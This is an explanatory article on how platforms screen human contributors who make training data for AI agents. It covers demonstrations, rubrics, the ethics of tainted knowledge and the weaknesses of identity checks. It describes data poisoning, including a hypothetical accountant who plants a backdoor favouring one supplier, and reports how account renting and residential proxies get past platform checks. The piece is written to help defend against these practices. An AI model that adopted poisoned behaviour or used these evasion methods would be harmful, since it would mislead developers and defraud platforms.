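# Screening contributors and tasks when crowds of people train AI agents

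## How people train AI agents and where screening takes place

An AI agent is a system that carries out a job in several steps using software, websites or other tools. It reads a screen or a file, acts, checks the result and continues. The companies that train agents (developers) start with models that have already learned from enormous amounts of text. They then buy records of people doing real work and people's verdicts on work an AI has done, which are much harder to obtain. Paid outside contributors produce much of this material, and they seldom deal with the developer. A platform recruits them, gives them tasks and sells their submissions to the developer. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier are among the best-known platforms. Screening is any check in this process that decides whether a person, a task or a submission is accepted.

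### What contributors make

The most direct kind of training material is the demonstration, a recording of a person doing a task, which the agent learns to imitate. Commercial developers mostly don't publish their methods, so the fullest public account comes from an open research project. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave contributors a program that runs in the background on their own computers and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the operating system's structured description of the buttons and fields on the screen. One task can produce thousands of signals, which software reduces to a trace, a step-by-step record of what the person saw and did. Traces average 18.6 steps. Each action is paired with a picture of the screen from just before the mouse began to move, because a later picture would show the cursor already on the right button and reveal the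 answer.

Training then raises the probability

$$P(a_i \mid I, s_0, a_0, \dots, s_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the action the person took at step $i$, $I$ is the instruction, and the $s$ and earlier $a$ terms are the screens and actions up to that point. Whatever the contributor did in that situation, the agent becomes more likely to do, shortcuts included.

A model that Wang and colleagues trained on recordings alone completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. After they had another model write out the reasoning for every step, their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test, but the scores aren't directly comparable because model size and data also changed. Demonstrations are also scarce. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a public collection of about 10,000 recorded tasks in 87 applications, describes the shortage of good continuous video as what is holding back computer-using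 agents. The collection totals about 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task.

A preference label is quicker to make because the contributor only picks the better of two answers. Mercor's *Accounting Expert* listing offers accountants $85 an hour to evaluate and compare model outputs in this way. Developers typically train a second model to predict such choices, then adjust the agent towards answers that the second model scores highly. The agent learns to give answers that contributors approve of, which are not always correct. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 contributors for a 2026 feature in The Verge, also reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*. He writes that this sort of grading produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs.

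Rubrics are the industry's attempt to create something like that test for all other tasks. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an agent's work; for an accounting task it might include "the final balance matches the bank statement". The agent attempts the task many times, software or another model scores each attempt against the list, and training reinforces the behavior in the high-scoring attempts. A careless criterion can do more harm than a careless preference label, which is one of thousands, because the criterion affects every attempt the rubric scores. There is also a good deal of side work: Dzieza met people who grade other people's rubrics, people who write the ideal answer, and people who explain, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, how they reached it.

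Agents also need an environment to practise in. Mercor calls building one "world-building": a group of, say, consultants or lawyers role-plays a team in its profession, with its own email, calendars and chat, and produces a hundred or more documents. Dzieza describes one case in which the subject was a fictional mining company deciding whether to enter the data centre business. A second team then sets tasks inside that world. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is an example of a finished environment, though Surge offers it as a test and not as training material. It has 50 simulated tax jobs with a total of 1,789 files, incomplete instructions and conflicting records. The environment limits what an agent can learn. If it contains no fraudulent invoices, for example, the agent gets no practice at noticing them.

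In adversarial testing, contributors try to make the model fail. Mercor's contributors call requests that the model cannot yet handle "stumpers". These take effort to find, since a model that can handle advanced physics may still tell a passenger to change between train lines that don't connect. Scale AI sells a related service, red-teaming, in which people try to provoke faulty or harmful behaviour. A failure changes the agent only after someone turns it into a new task, a rubric or a corrected answer, which is then used in training to target that weakness.

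### An accountant records a reconciliation

This example follows one submission by a composite accountant from start to finish to show where checks can go. The platforms' advertisements for accountants mostly ask for tasks, rubrics and evaluations rather than recordings, so the recording stage follows the OpenCUA procedure. Her job is to reconcile a ledger, which means comparing a company's own record of its transactions with the bank's and explaining every difference. Suppose the ledger shows $41,300 and the bank shows $40,550. She finds that a $720 payment to a supplier and a $30 bank fee are missing from the ledger. After she records both, the figures agree.

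Recruitment begins with an advertisement, such as Mercor's for a *General Accounting Expert*, which offers $50 to $70 an hour to people in the United States or Canada with at least three years as a staff or senior accountant. The work includes reconciliations with a known final balance. Mercor says that applying for its *Financial Accountant* role takes 20 to 30 minutes and involves a résumé, an interview with an AI based on the résumé, and a form. Prolific's *AI Trainer* role requires a skills test and verifiable experience as a fully qualified certified public accountant, while micro1 stresses that applicants for its *Accounting Specialist* role need no background in AI. One contributor in The Verge's feature also had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software.

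The first screening point is entry to the platform. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its global talent pool. A low acceptance rate mostly reflects how many people apply, and doesn't show how many unsuitable people get in. Mercor also reuses completed application steps, so nobody takes the same interview twice. Because some people sell their accounts, the platform has to trust that the person working months later is the one who passed.

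The second screening point is task assignment, when somebody decides whether a task should go out at all and whether a particular contributor should get it. According to *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra, Surge lets its customers specify narrow profiles for the people who do their work. Matching within a project can be much looser. Dzieza describes managers announcing new tasks on Slack, a workplace chat service, and contributors dropping everything to grab them before they ran out. One contributor told Bianet that tasks on their project went within seconds. In such cases, the platform chooses the group of contributors, and each task goes to whoever in the group claims it first.

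She does the reconciliation with the recorder running, reviews and edits the recording, writes a sentence describing the goal and submits it. Submission is the third point where screening takes place. In the OpenCUA project, people checked every task by hand and marked it rejected, ok, good or excellent. They required more than 15 steps and threw out anything under five. They graded each task on how clear its goal was and how varied and complex the task was. The grade did not depend on whether every step was right. Wang and colleagues had deliberately dropped the usual demand for flawless demonstrations, because an agent trained only on perfect work never learns to recover from a mistake.

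The errors are addressed at the fourth point, acceptance into the training set. Here a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared the screens before and after each action and judged whether the action was correct and necessary. Training skipped the steps that failed this check. The same model clarified vaguely worded goals and scored each recording for how well it matched its goal, how efficient it was and how difficult it was. A person can therefore pass entry screening, get the task and have her submission approved, but still have part of it dropped before training.

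What remains goes into a training run with tens of thousands of other recordings, and the resulting agent is a little more likely to look for an unrecorded fee when two balances disagree. There is already a market for that skill. Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* describes how customers can provide bank exports and ledger files and get an annotated report that flags the discrepancies.

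### Who can see what

The accountant would probably not know whose agent she had trained. On the projects Dzieza investigated, managers used a codename for the work and called the developer "the client", and contributors who worked out the client's identity could not tell even their colleagues. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports the same practices, along with non-disclosure agreements, on older platforms such as Appen and Telus. It cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation which found that gig workers in Africa had helped the United States military without knowing it. Contributors cannot refuse a task because of its purpose if they don't know what that purpose is.

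The platform has far more information about the contributor than the developer does. It has the contributor's résumé and interview, and often a detailed record of the working day. Mercor's contributors, for example, run a program called Insightful that tracks their activity to the second, though Dzieza found that some switch it off. According to a Wall Street Journal article by Katherine Bindley, republished by Mint, Mercor uses the program to confirm that people are working during the hours they bill and are not using AI to do the critiquing. The platform is less able to see how a submission affects the agent, because the developer does the training.

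The developer is in roughly the opposite position. It knows what the material is for and can measure the agent afterwards, but it learns about contributors through the platform. Companies rarely publish how much of this information the platform passes on, and the public often cannot tell which firms are involved. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted at least 30 intermediaries working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some intermediaries employ their staff, while Outlier hires independent contractors and pays them by the task. Elsewhere, contracts pass through further subsidiaries before they reach a worker. Some checks, such as whether a particular chemist should be writing a particular task for a particular model, require knowledge of both the contributor and the purpose of the work, and no single party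 in such a chain is sure to have both.

Workforce figures are less reliable than they look, though Mercor's are the most consistent. The company told The Verge that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article from August, reports that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Mint's figure of "over 30,000" instead counts everyone Mercor hired during 2025. If 30,000 is the weekly headcount, the payments come to about $930 per person per week. At the average of $85 an hour that Sacra takes from earlier disclosures, that is eleven hours' work, so for many contributors this is a side job.

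Scale AI claims more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", according to Dzieza, while Sacra puts its contractors at about 300,000. The figures may differ because the larger one counts everyone who ever signed up, but neither source confirms this. Neither figure separates Outlier from the rest of Scale. The available figure for Surge AI is an outside estimate from Sacra of about 50,000 expert contractors. Sacra also estimates that Surge had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, from about a dozen developers.

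### Why expert work is harder to check

Early labelling work was easy to check. If four people say a photograph contains a bicycle and a fifth says it doesn't, the fifth is probably wrong, and anyone at the platform can settle the matter by looking. Pay was correspondingly low. Dias puts the average for small online tasks of this kind in Brazil at under $2 an hour. By contrast, Mercor's August 2026 listing *Accounting Expert* offers $130 to $160 an hour to accountants who will define what excellent work looks like and score samples against that definition.

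Developers pay that because the contributor has something the model may lack. Mercor's *Accounting Expert is no longer accepting applications* makes this the selling point, telling finance professionals that AI research teams come to the company for judgement "they can't generate on their own". But a model that lacks this judgement is also poor at checking the submission. Stumpers have this problem by design, because contributors are paid for finding something the model gets wrong.

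The old remedy of having several people do the same task has become expensive. One retail expert in The Verge's feature started with a target of eight hours per task. At $75 an hour, one version would cost $600 and three independent versions $1,800, and a disagreement between experts would not necessarily mean that one of them had made a mistake. So one person often produces the item alone at home, and a reviewer reads it later. When the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots to help write her prompts and make them sound human.

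Platforms try to keep the work checkable. Mercor wants accounting tasks with a definite right answer and rules out "subjective judgment calls". This helps reviewers catch a wrong total, but it helps much less in checking how the contributor reached it. In the reconciliation above, a lazy accountant could skip the search for the supplier payment and the bank fee and book $750 to miscellaneous expenses, which accountants call a plug. The ledger would then show $40,550, matching the bank, and a rubric that covered only the balance would pass it. A model comparing screens before and after would detect an entry typed correctly into the right field. An agent trained on enough such recordings would learn to make differences disappear without explaining them, whether the recordings came from a tired contributor or from one engaged in poisoning, the deliberate planting of bad training material. Catching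 the plug takes a reviewer who knows bookkeeping and watches what the accountant did.

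## What makes a contribution unsafe or unethical

The phrase "unsafe or unethical expertise" covers at least five different problems, and a check designed for one is often useless against the others. For example, a tired accountant and a saboteur can both submit the same $750 plug, an unsupported entry that makes the accounts balance. The platform can retrain the tired accountant or stop using her, but if the contributor is a saboteur, someone should review everything she has ever submitted. The phrase also covers several kinds of people who have little in common with a saboteur, including scrupulously honest scientists.

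### Five problems, and how they differ from poor work

Dangerous knowledge is true and honestly given, but it could help someone do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that a capable person could work out in detail. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing out the few facts that matter saves an adversary from having to search for them, even if all the facts are already public. Experts are especially likely to create this hazard because much of what they are paid for is knowing which published methods work.

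In poisoning, the contributor intends harm and hides it from the developer. Her material can be false, which puts it outside Bostrom's concept, but it doesn't have to be. An accountant planting a backdoor might reconcile every ledger correctly except those containing invoices from one supplier, which she always approves. Red-teamers also write unpleasant material on purpose, but this isn't poisoning, because the developer knows about it and asked for it.

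Some material is unethical to contribute because the contributor had no right to share it, such as a former employer's real ledger. It may still be accurate, useful and harmless to the public. Bostrom lists the loss of a firm's secrets to a competitor as an intellectual property hazard. Unlike the danger of a pathogen sequence, this problem would disappear if the firm gave permission. But permission has limits. *Consent and its discontents* discusses UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, and suggests that some uses look permissible at first but later turn into something objectionable. It is not obvious that a patient who agreed to medical research also agreed to have their data used to train a commercial agent.

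Skill in wronging people means practised fraud, manipulation or coercion. It overlaps with dangerous knowledge, but a con artist, unlike a virologist, harms people as part of ordinary work. The techniques are often well known, so the agent would gain fluency in them rather than secret information. Bostrom uses the term "template hazard" for the risk that people pick up habits from a bad role model, often without noticing. The term applies almost literally to a demonstration, which the agent is meant to imitate.

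The last problem is the contested judgement, a preference label or rubric that takes a side where informed and decent people disagree. For example, a rubric might give full marks only to answers that tell a dying patient everything. Some doctors and families would agree with it and others wouldn't, and no fact settles the matter, but the agent will learn it the same way it learns arithmetic.

Poor work doesn't meet the task's standard. A more skilled contributor could fix it, and whoever made the mistake would normally accept the correction. All five problems can occur in excellent work, so a reviewer who looks only for errors will miss most of them.

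| Problem | What a checker needs to know | What could make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | What it adds to the agent's abilities, and who will use the agent | Limits on who can use the agent |
| Poisoning | What the contributor intended, or a pattern across many submissions | Nothing |
| Material shared without the right | Who owns it and what they agreed to | The owner's permission |
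| Skill in wronging people | Whether the agent will learn to do it or to recognise it | Rewriting it as material for detection |
| Contested judgement | Which views exist and which one the contributor holds | Collecting the other views too |
| Poor work | The right answer | Correction |

Poisoning is the hardest to tell from poor work, because a competent saboteur would try to look careless. A single plug for a supplier doesn't prove sabotage, but it would be difficult to blame tiredness for twenty that all benefit the same supplier.

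### Five hard cases

A virologist with a clean record and good intentions can still contribute something dangerous. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) gives the example of Australian scientists who were trying to control periodic mouse plagues with an infectious contraceptive. They spliced one foreign gene into a mild mousepox virus. The modified virus killed even vaccinated mice, which raised the possibility that someone could modify smallpox in a similar way. Miller and Selgelid call the scientists the original users of the research, and the worry was about secondary users with other purposes.

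No background check would have flagged these scientists, so their case has to be judged on content. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a similar shift in biosecurity policy, from controlling technologies to examining research itself, under the influence of a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. That report listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including any that would make a vaccine ineffective. Such a list still needs a threshold, because almost all knowledge has some harmful use. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, includes one in his definition, which requires the risk of bad use to be high enough that it is unclear whether the person may go ahead. A virologist explaining how vaccines work falls well below that threshold, but one explaining how a virus might evade them may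 not. In the second case, it matters whether the developer is training a public chatbot or a tool for a vaccine laboratory.

Whether the penetration tester's contribution is safe depends on how it is used. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computers and report the weaknesses. A criminal could produce the same trace, because the contract that authorizes her work never appears on the screen. An agent that imitates the trace learns how to break in but not to ask permission first. Miller and Selgelid describe the same difficulty in research on defending against biological weapons, which requires much of the same knowledge as building them. The tester could reduce the problem by recording herself checking which systems she may attack. She might also be breaking a confidentiality agreement if she demonstrates weaknesses she found in a client's systems.

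A platform can tell little about a debt collector's submission from his job title. One collector may patiently work out a repayment plan, while another falsely tells a debtor that the police are on their way. The platform would have to listen to the calls, because the difference lies in what the collectors say, sentence by sentence. Many practices between those extremes are contested, such as phoning six times a day or calling someone at work. Whether a contribution is acceptable also depends on how the agent will be used. Pressure that people tolerate from a human collector, who has to go home in the evening, may be intolerable from an agent that can phone everyone all the time.

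The tax adviser's work is lawful, and nobody has hidden anything. Some people think it is ordinary prudence, and others think it helps the rich avoid paying their share. Miller and Selgelid insist on distinguishing morality from law, and add that not every immoral practice should be illegal. The platform treats legal tax avoidance as wrong if it rejects the adviser, and as acceptable if it uses her idea of good advice as the standard. It can make the choice less stark, but not avoid it, by asking for a rubric that rewards explaining the lawful options and their risks rather than achieving the smallest tax bill. The decision therefore depends mostly on the values of whoever writes the rule.

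The last case is the reformed fraudster who now teaches fraud detection. His conviction shows that he has lied for money before, so a platform has good reason to inspect his submissions more closely, but it doesn't show that what he submits is harmful. An annotated list of warning signs in a fake invoice mainly teaches an agent to spot fakes, although a determined forger could learn from it too. A recording of him talking a pensioner out of her savings would teach the agent to do the same. His record therefore affects how much a platform should trust him, but whether his contribution is harmful depends on what he makes and what the developer does with it. Some people would still object to using skills he learned by defrauding people, even if he were honest, the material were safe and the agent did nothing but catch fraudsters.

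### Whether wrongly gained knowledge may be used at all

Doctors and philosophers have argued about that last objection for decades, over far greater wrongs. At the Dachau concentration camp, Nazi scientists held prisoners in tanks of icy water or left them naked in the cold to study how people die of hypothermia. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, puts the number of prisoners at 300 to 400, of whom about 80 died. Caplan became involved in the debate in 1988, when the physiologist Robert Pozos asked his opinion on using the results. Pozos studied hypothermia in consenting volunteers, whom he could never cool to near-lethal temperatures.

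Caplan rejects the argument that national security justifies using such information, though he found that many countries' armed forces had used it. He accepts its use if there is no other way to save lives or prevent disability or intense suffering. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, which discusses cell lines derived from aborted foetuses, goes further, arguing that a causal link to past wrongdoing does not make present research unethical, and that using the results is ethically required when the benefits are valuable enough.

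Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, collect the arguments for and against using Nazi data. They argue that the objection is to what people do with the numbers, so the common defence that numbers are morally neutral doesn't answer it. A researcher who builds on the results may appear to endorse the methods, and later scientists may conclude that atrocities are forgivable if the data are good. They also discuss a proposal by the philosopher Quinn, who links dignity to control over one's own life and would therefore give victims or their families control over the data. Farahani and Janhonen instead propose a review board that includes victims' representatives and approves only uses with a substantial expected health benefit.

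It is unclear whether the Dachau data are reliable. NOVA quotes Leo Alexander, an American army doctor whose 1945 report recommended immediately adopting the rewarming method from Dachau. He later concluded that the results were undependable, while Pozos and another hypothermia researcher, John Hayward, maintained that they were useful. Berger (1990), in *Nazi Science*, reviewed the experiments and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. *Ethics in scientific communication* calls the data worthless and criticises the debate about using them for glamorising them. If that is right, people spent a lot of effort debating the ethics of using worthless data. A platform considering the fraudster's material should check its accuracy before debating whether its origin makes it unethical to use.

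The Pernkopf atlas, a collection of anatomical paintings made largely in Vienna under a committed Nazi, avoids this problem because many surgeons regard the paintings as excellent. Yee, Zubovic and colleagues (2019) report in *Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* that Vienna's anatomical institute received at least 1,377 bodies of executed people during the Nazi period. Of the atlas's 791 illustrations, 41 definitely depict such victims, and the origin of about 350 is unknown.

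Yee and colleagues also describe a modern operation on a woman whose knee pain was so severe that she had considered having the leg amputated. The surgeon, an expert with 30 years' experience, couldn't find the nerve. No colleague knew the procedure better, and no other available atlas had enough detail. During a pause in the operation, the surgeon chose to consult Pernkopf's atlas, Yee emailed the images, and the patient recovered without pain. The justification drew on the Vienna Protocol, a ruling by Rabbi Joseph Polak that permits use only if it serves to save life, the user knows the history, and the victims are honoured. This patient was not about to die, so Yee and colleagues were already reading "saving life" rather broadly.

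The worry about encouraging future wrongdoing is stronger when a platform pays contributors than when a researcher cites unethical experiments. Citing the Dachau experiments today can't cause another one, but a platform offering $100 an hour for internal company documents may well cause somebody to copy them. This is a strong reason to refuse stolen files and a much weaker reason to refuse a fraudster whose crimes ended ten years ago, provided that the platform isn't advertising for new crimes. Caplan's condition that there be no other way to get the information is harder for the fraudster to meet, since investigators and bank staff also know how fraud works. But his victims stand to gain from better detection, and Caplan designed the condition for a very different kind of wrong. There is a reasonable case for accepting his material and refusing the files unless their owner agrees.

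The requirement to acknowledge the source is harder to meet. Caplan warns that tainted information becomes part of general knowledge without anyone seeing how it was obtained. Training an agent hides the origins of information very efficiently. Many libraries have put a note inside the Pernkopf atlas, but a trained model has no comparable place for a note about one recording among tens of thousands. Any acknowledgement has to go into the provenance record, so somebody must ask about origins before the training run.

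### The argument for screening

Showing that some contributions are harmful is not enough to justify screening, which costs money and rejects good people by mistake. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Agents gain abilities from contributors that they would otherwise lack.
2. Some of these abilities raise expected harm.
3. Screening removes a material share of them.
4. What is lost through screening is worth less than the harm averted.

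Miller and Selgelid suggest a crude way to quantify danger: multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. If contributors' material raises the probability by $\Delta p$, the outcome has a disvalue of $D$, and screening removes a share $r$ of the increase, then screening is worthwhile when

$$r \cdot \Delta p \cdot D > C$$

where $C$ is everything lost, including the value of good material turned away. If any factor on the left is close to zero, the argument fails.

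The usual objection to the first premise is that the model's training data already contains the material. If a method is in textbooks, a contributor who explains it adds nothing, and $\Delta p$ is zero. Bostrom's attention hazard is a good reply, since an expert's selection from the public material can be more useful than the material itself. Developers also pay experts specifically for what their models can't do, but they are paying for the useful part, so this doesn't prove that the dangerous part is new. The direct test is to train two copies of an agent, one with the material and one without, and compare their abilities. Researchers have tried versions of this by withholding dangerous knowledge from models.

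Miller and Selgelid argue that the possibility of misuse by others creates an ethical dilemma, which they don't think good intentions resolve. One might reply that a new ability harms nobody until somebody misuses it, and that the harm is then the misuser's fault. Douglas calls a related view scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may make decisions about research without morally appraising its likely uses. A contributor could likewise leave the consequences to the developer, who controls access to the finished agent, but this is a weak defence if the contributor doesn't even know who the developer is.

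They raise a more troubling objection themselves, which is that nobody may be able to estimate the probabilities. They doubt that anyone could realistically have predicted the mousepox result. The best answer is to settle for rough categories and measure what can be measured, such as how much an agent helps people attempt a realistic but harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and how much it helps defenders with their own tasks.

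The second premise also suits only three of the five problems, namely dangerous knowledge, poisoning and skill in wronging people. It doesn't suit stolen files, because handing over an employer's ledger wrongs the employer immediately, even if no further damage could follow. Nor does it suit contested judgements, because people disagree about what $D$ is. Miller and Selgelid acknowledge the criticism that weighing outcomes in this way neglects rights. The reason to screen out stolen files is therefore mainly ownership and consent, and the reason to watch contested judgements is fairness to people who hold other views.

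One objection to the third premise is that screening has to detect intentions, which Miller and Selgelid describe as extremely difficult to verify. Banning topics may also backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, so a detailed public list of banned topics would partly serve as a guide for adversaries. For weapons research, Miller and Selgelid suggest checking physical facts instead, such as whether a laboratory holds more of a pathogen than defensive work requires. Platforms can check equivalent facts, such as what a recording contains and whether an owner has given permission.

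To test this, a platform could plant known bad submissions and count how many get through. It would also have to test the agent, because catching 80% of the submissions may not remove 80% of the ability. If ten contributors explain the same dangerous technique and one explanation is enough to learn it, the agent can still learn it after the platform stops eight of them.

The arithmetic behind the fourth premise can count against screening. Suppose ten of 10,000 submissions are harmful, and a check catches eight of them but wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. It blocks eight harmful submissions and about 200 good ones. Even ignoring the resources the check uses, screening is worthwhile only if a harmful submission does more than 25 times as much damage as a good one does good. A submission involving a pathogen could plausibly do that much damage, but one involving an overbearing debt collector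 probably wouldn't.

Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may be so much larger than the harms. He adds that restrictions have often served special interests, which should worry anyone whose screening rules come from a company with products to sell. The argument from academic freedom is weaker here than in a university, because a rejected contributor can still publish what she knows, although she loses the income.

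Miller and Selgelid's most practical answer is to look for a third option before accepting the trade-off, such as publishing a finding without the details needed to replicate the experiment. A platform could similarly turn the fraudster's recording into a set of warning signs, or reserve the virologist's answers for an agent that only vetted laboratories can use. To measure whether the remaining losses are acceptable, it could have independent experts re-examine a random sample of what it rejected, then train a test agent on the material they would have kept.

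## Verifying who contributors are

Platforms make many trust decisions before an applicant has done any work. They check a passport, phone number or degree, and perhaps a criminal record, then open an account. Each check establishes a narrow fact, such as whether a university awarded the degree on the résumé, but not what the applicant intends. A saboteur with a real name, good qualifications and no convictions would probably pass them all.

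Identity checks are still useful because they make it harder for a banned person to return and give the platform somebody to hold responsible if it later finds twenty suspicious ledger entries. Both benefits depend on the account holder being the person at the keyboard, but there is now a trade in accounts, so the two may be different people.

### Names, faces and places

*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes the usual sign-up process at companies such as Scale AI's Outlier. Applicants enter a name, address and phone number, confirm the number through a link, provide identity and tax details, and set up payment, usually through PayPal. The account is then "ready to task". Much of this process is automatic because the companies want to recruit quickly.

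When a platform asks for photo ID, software can check the document for signs of tampering and compare its photograph with a new picture of the applicant. Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts the pair if the two lists are close enough. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine applicants who have aged or have a bad camera. A match shows that the document's owner was probably in front of the camera at that moment, but not who will do the tasks later. Repeating the match at random times during work helps, unless the owner is cooperating with the person doing the tasks and appears on camera for each check.

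The phone check establishes even less, only that somebody with access to the phone read a message. A tax number can show that a name and a number belong together, and it gives the authorities a person to tax, but it doesn't reveal where the money ends up, since an account owner can privately pass on a share of the wages.

Platforms check location mainly through a person's internet address. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the real address behind one belonging to the VPN company, but those addresses are well known and platforms block them. To get around the block, people use residential proxies, which route the connection through an ordinary household's address. A contributor on another continent can then appear to be connecting from a home in Madrid, because the check only establishes where the connection comes out.

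### Records and qualifications

Sanctions screening compares an applicant's name, date of birth and country with government lists of people and organisations that companies may not do business with. It can find a listed person who applies under their own name. It also produces false matches for people with common names, and it can miss a real match when a name can be spelled in different ways in the Latin alphabet. A sanctioned person using somebody else's passport will pass, because the software checks the details of the passport's owner.

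A criminal record check also depends on the name. A clean result means that the searcher found no conviction for that name in the places searched, which may not include every country where the applicant has lived. The check also misses offences that nobody prosecuted. If it does find a conviction, its relevance depends on the task. An old fraud conviction is relevant to someone handling invoices, but it would be a poor reason to keep a translator from comparing two translations.

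Employment checks can expose an invented career, provided that the checker finds the former employer's contact details independently instead of calling the number on the résumé. They confirm dates and job titles more easily than competence. A former employer may also be unaware of misconduct, such as a skilled accountant taking a copy of its ledger.

Credentials are easier to verify in some professions than in others. An American state board can confirm that it licensed a certified public accountant, and a university can confirm a doctorate, but retail managers and debt collectors have no comparable register. Even a genuine licence has to be matched to the applicant, since anyone can copy a name and licence number from a public list. Rechecking the licence later is also sensible, because the board may have suspended it.

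A platform may not verify contributors' credentials at all. Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to supply specialists to train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts what Inc. magazine found in internal documents about the programme, covering March 2023 to April 2024. According to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish, wrong information and reasoning written by a chatbot. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also recalled that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the group, who then spammed all of the tasks. Some people whom Scale removed came back by using a VPN.

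Scale rejected the story. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the article was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). That claim concerns what reached Google, and it could be true even if nobody had checked contributors' degrees. The statements about missing checks and the 800 spammers come from former workers' recollections, so the number deserves some caution. The spammers seem to have wanted easy money, and nothing in Landymore's account suggests sabotage, but a saboteur would not have found it difficult to join a programme that pays for gibberish.

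Scale AI now advertises that it will match a developer's project to "verified domain experts, fast". A developer buying this service should ask what Scale verified, with whom and how recently. The word "verified" is far less informative than a statement that the university confirmed the degree last month.

### Interviews and monitoring

An AI-run interview costs the platform little and can expose someone who bought a chemistry account without knowing any chemistry. But passing it shows only that somebody gave good answers once, perhaps with help. *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025) describes an August 2025 report from Anthropic that North Korean operatives had used its Claude assistant to prepare for interviews and get programming jobs. Anthropic thought that these people couldn't write code or even communicate professionally without it. An interview that a model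 can pass is therefore poor evidence about the human, and it also can't replace a test of moral judgement.

Reusing an interview, as Mercor does, saves honest applicants time, but anyone who later buys the account also gets the benefit of the passed interview. Repeating interviews can be a burden, though, and Outlier workers complained about repeated, unpaid AI interviews, according to The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. A platform could limit this burden by paying for short repeat interviews and holding them only when the work becomes more sensitive or the account shows signs of having changed hands, such as a new computer and a new typing rhythm on the same day.

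Monitoring is the only one of these checks that can directly detect a change of person, because it continues after sign-up. The Guardian's interviewees described Hubstaff, a program that takes screenshots, and Mercor uses Insightful. Such programs can show that a computer was active, which applications were open and whether text was pasted in one large block, but not who was typing or what happened on a second device. A careful saboteur would look busy and competent. Monitoring also records a great deal about honest people, including any private message that is open when the program takes a screenshot.

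### The trade in accounts

In the first of three tests of the account trade, AlgorithmWatch's reporters used the name Bartolome and a Spanish phone number, and followed a Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. A man calling himself Felix, who had a Kenyan number, wanted somebody in Spain to help him open an Outlier account. He began the registration through a residential proxy in Spain, using Bartolome's number. Outlier sent a text message and requested photo ID, at which point the reporters broke off contact. Felix said he got ten such accounts a day.

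The reporters never uploaded the ID, so the test doesn't prove that Outlier would have approved the account. It does show how the scheme gets past a document check without forging anything. The ID would have been genuine and Bartolome's face would have matched it, but Bartolome would not have done the work.

The reporters also tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan offered a European one for $70 that supposedly earned $35 an hour. After they paid, he asked for $30 more for a "fraud extension", then another $50. They stopped after paying $100 and never received an account. Some sellers who advertise accounts are evidently just defrauding people who want to deceive the platforms.

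For the last test, the reporters posed as Tudor, a Romanian account owner who would pay 40% of the earnings to whoever did the tasks. One man from India offered to sell an Indian account for $25, though few people wanted one because Indian pay rates were low. The other six who discussed the offer were from Kenya. One showed a Canadian account and said he had worked on it the previous week and its owner gave him half the earnings. Another sent images naming projects he had done on an Italian account, with dates and the address of the Italian proxy. Images can be faked, but these are the investigation's best evidence that people do real tasks on other people's accounts.

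The investigation also includes signs that detection sometimes works. A man called Mugo, who offered a team for mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He was sure the proxy hadn't caused the blocks, but he didn't know what had. If he was telling the truth, Outlier was using some signal beyond the internet address. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also said it had begun banning many more people.

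AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier's spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor "must pass identity verification before accessing work", that the company also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. These measures don't rule out Felix's method, because his accounts would have passed identity verification under somebody else's name.

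Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which quotes the article. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it, and said it was still investigating. Like Outlier in its response to AlgorithmWatch, the leading training companies said they ban the resale of accounts and have safeguards. With so many groups, the trade is easy to find, but we can't tell from their number how many accounts work, since a group might contain several real sellers or only people like Rehan.

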